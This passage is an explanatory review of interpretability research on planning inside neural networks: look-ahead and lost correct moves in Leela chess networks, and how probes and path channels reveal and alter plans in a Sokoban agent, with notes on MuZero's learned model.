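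These results apply to an unusual set of puzzles, which often begin with a sacrifice. The opponent's reply therefore lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. In the other 17%, the effects were weaker, and the special link in layer 12 mattered less than the head's other links combined. Some of this mechanism may therefore be specific to sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues also studied only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares different lines, as a search does.

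In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms at each distance, and that it considers more than one sequence of moves. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. Lin and colleagues divided a newer Leela network into sparse features and found that the features supporting different candidate moves work largely in parallel. This fits Cruz's finding that the network considers multiple sequences, although a network can weigh several first moves at once without following any of them very far.

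### Right moves that disappear

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek show that the network often looks ahead and finds a winning line but doesn't play its first move. They read a policy from each layer of the network by switching off everything that later layers would add. When these policies played each other, the layer 5 policy had an Elo rating of 993, the layer 10 policy 1,082, the second-to-last layer's policy 1,670, and the full network 2,268. The last few layers therefore add most of the network's strength.

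However, the network also discards some correct answers. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the right move is the top choice at some layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. The winning line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles and involves a sacrifice in 87.3%. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

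The network still seems to look ahead in the forgotten puzzles, which makes a breakdown in look-ahead a less likely cause of its failure there. The researchers repeated the three tests on these puzzles and found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could predict the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles and 90% of solved ones. In one forgotten puzzle, switching off the special link in layer 12 cut the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead was supporting that move even though the network didn't play it.

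They then looked at 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the network showed signs of look-ahead and still ranked the right move first one layer before the end. When they switched off the link, the move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they switched off all the head's other links. Switching off a similar link in layer 13 as well raised the share from 29.9% to 44.4%. These are minimum estimates, because the information can also travel by other routes. Still, in many forgotten puzzles the network may have found the right move by recognising a pattern.

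The network also has a value output, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. The researchers had to make both moves on the board to get these values, so they don't show that the network ignored its own estimate when choosing. In the puzzle position itself, the value output gave an average winning chance of only 21.6%, with a draw more likely. After the right move, the average was 75.6%. So the value output usually shows a likely win only after the right move has been made.

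### A preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour caution. To test this, they used measures from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and the threats each side faces. For each layer's policy, they calculated

preference for a concept = Σ (probability of a move) × (change in the concept after that move)

Suppose a policy gives 80% to a quiet move that improves king safety by 30 points, and 20% to a sacrifice that reduces it by 50. Its preference for king safety is the average change weighted by these probabilities, 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 50 = 14. Early and middle layers tended to favour attacking moves, while later layers put more weight on protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

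The researchers then found a small change to the hidden state that would reduce one of these preferences, and applied it to every square. The best setting reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, one layer before the end. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly missed. It also recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting. Random changes to the hidden state helped much less.

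This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but it doesn't show that caution caused 71.7% of them. The same setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, and a bolder network will do better on puzzles that reward sacrifices whether or not it had found the right move earlier. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety measures were only proxies for captures, checks and sacrifices, and three of the four worked better than that would explain. After the last layer's attention step, 63.4% of forgotten puzzles are still solved, so the researchers locate much of the problem in the rest of that layer. They don't know exactly how the network implements its caution. Lin and colleagues found a similar fault in their newer network, where the signal for an irrelevant pawn pushed it towards a cautious move and away from mate in one.

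### Does tree search repair the error?

In normal use, Leela's network guides a tree search, and the search corrects nearly all of these errors. The table shows how often the engine played the right first move in the forgotten puzzles, depending on how many positions it could search. In the second row, the policy from one layer before the end guided the search.

| Source of the policy | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
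|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| One layer earlier | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

The search succeeds because it makes moves on a real board. The full network typically gives the right move a probability of about 16%, so the search soon tries it. The value output then usually rates the resulting position as winning, and the search passes that value back to the original position.

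Leela's last layer is useful in other positions, despite the results in the table. Without search, the policy from one layer earlier finds only 76.7% of the right moves in the solved puzzles. Most sacrifices in ordinary games are probably bad, so caution about them is usually sensible, but it fails in the rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

The training objective doesn't seem to be at fault either. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. These positions most likely never came up in training. If they had, the network would have learned to play the right move.

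### Reading a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without search or a separate model of what its actions do. The agent uses a 2019 design called DRC. Bush and colleagues note that such agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban and play better with extra time before acting.

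Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This is broader than the usual definition of planning as choosing actions with the help of a model, which would exclude this agent.

The agent's hidden state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The agent updates these numbers three times before every action. For each square, Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Another probe predicted how the agent would next step onto the square. The simplest probes were given only the 32 numbers for a single square, but they did far better than probes given the board instead.

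When the researchers drew the answers for all squares as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the drawings showed the agent planning a short route that wouldn't work and then replacing it with a longer one. In another, the agent changed which box would go to which target. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the predictions became steadily more accurate. These examples suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, although this part of the evidence depends largely on how people interpret the drawings.

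The strongest evidence comes from changing the plan. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. A probe has learned a list of 32 weights for each answer it can give. The researchers left the board unchanged and added the weights for "never" to the hidden state at squares on the short route, and the weights for the desired direction at the start of the long route.

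After this intervention, the agent walked the long way round in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer the researchers changed. Random weights of similar size had the same effect in about 30%. This suggests that the arrows influence the agent's behaviour rather than just happening to match it. Making the agent push a box along a longer route was harder and worked in 56% to 81% of levels. The results cover 200 levels of each type, but these were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

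The agent's plans also developed alongside its ability to benefit from extra time to think. Bush and colleagues saved copies of the agent throughout its first 50 million training steps. The more accurately the probes could read a copy's plans, the more extra levels that copy solved when given time to think.

### How the path grows square by square

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of the mechanism in another trained network of the same design. They didn't need probes, because many of the network's 96 channels correspond directly to a direction. Each channel holds one number per square, and a high number in a "push right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right.

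Suppose a box is on the first square of a row and its target is on the fifth. In simplified form, the network first activates "push right" on square 1, where the box is, and on square 4, next to the target. One set of weights then extends the path forwards, from square 1 to square 2. Another set extends it backwards, from square 4 to square 3. The two parts now meet, completing the path. Other weights let a path turn a corner, but they are weaker than the weights for going straight, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

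Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights that extend a path carry these numbers back along it, erasing the last few steps so that another route can replace it. If two routes remain, such as right-then-down and down-then-right, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes divide, and soon only the stronger route stays active. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

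This mechanism predicts the next square after each push, so the network has learned part of a model even though it was trained without one. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the numbers along a path don't reflect its length. The agent usually picks a shorter path because its two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. The agent evaluates its plans in the sense that blocked routes disappear, but it doesn't add up the penalties along each route and compare the totals.

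Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers extend what the agent could do. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, where paths are fairly short. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which keeps longer paths stable, the agent solved a 40 by 40 level.

### How far can MuZero trust its model?

MuZero looks ahead because its designers built in a tree search. It is uncertain how accurate its predictions are, because Schrittwieser and colleagues didn't require its learned model to represent the board or screen accurately.

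*What model does MuZero learn?* examined how well the model evaluates policies that differ from those MuZero has played, and found that it has difficulty evaluating unfamiliar ones. This is a serious limitation because search improves a policy by finding better moves than the agent usually plays, and the model is less reliable for those moves.

Search still helps because MuZero's policy keeps it close to familiar play. Suppose the policy gives one action a probability of 0.70 and another 0.02, and the search has made 49 visits, 30 of them to the first action and none to the second. With the constant c at 1.25, the bonus for the unfamiliar action is 1.25 × 0.02 × √49, or about 0.18. The familiar action scores about 1.0, from a rescaled value of 0.8 and a bonus of about 0.20. The search therefore keeps examining the familiar action, where the model is more accurate. Staying close to the policy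 protects MuZero from many of its model's errors, but it also limits how much the search can improve on that policy.

Errors can also grow with depth, since each imagined step builds on the one before and training covers only five steps in a row. If each step had an independent 2% chance of a serious error, a five-step line would be free of serious errors about 90% of the time and a twenty-step line about 67%. In practice, much longer searches helped MuZero in Go about as much as they helped AlphaZero, but slightly lowered its scores in Atari. The policy may explain part of the success in Go, since the deepest branches of the search tree mostly follow moves to which it assigns high probability.

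### What counts as evidence of planning

Good results alone are weak evidence that a network plans. The Sokoban agent solves more levels when it has extra time to compute before moving, but some process other than planning could also benefit from that time. A successful probe is better evidence, but it can pick up signals that merely accompany the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier Sokoban probes had picked up such signals. Using the probes to alter the agent's own planned movements changed its next action as intended in 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% using the path channels. For planned box movements, the difference was small (82.5% and 86.3%).

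If researchers change an agent's plan and the agent carries out the new one, its behavior is much harder to explain without planning. Bush and colleagues did this over whole levels. Jenner and colleagues mostly removed information from Leela's network and saw the right move become less likely. This shows that the network uses the information, but not that someone could give it a different plan.

In the Sokoban network, 59 of the 96 channels hold parts of paths. Wiping these channels' memory at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of those 37. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four more networks trained separately, so the mechanism is not an accident of one training run. But Sokoban suits this kind of analysis because a plan can be drawn on the board. Bush and colleagues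 leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in other environments.

Nobody has a comparable account of Leela's network. Jenner and colleagues identified some of the squares and links involved, but not the procedure that connects them. Their 22,500 puzzles are also only 2.5% of the original set, mainly because the smaller network could handle many of the rest. Even a full account of look-ahead would not be enough to predict the network's moves, because in all 8,648 forgotten puzzles the network found the winning line but did not play it.
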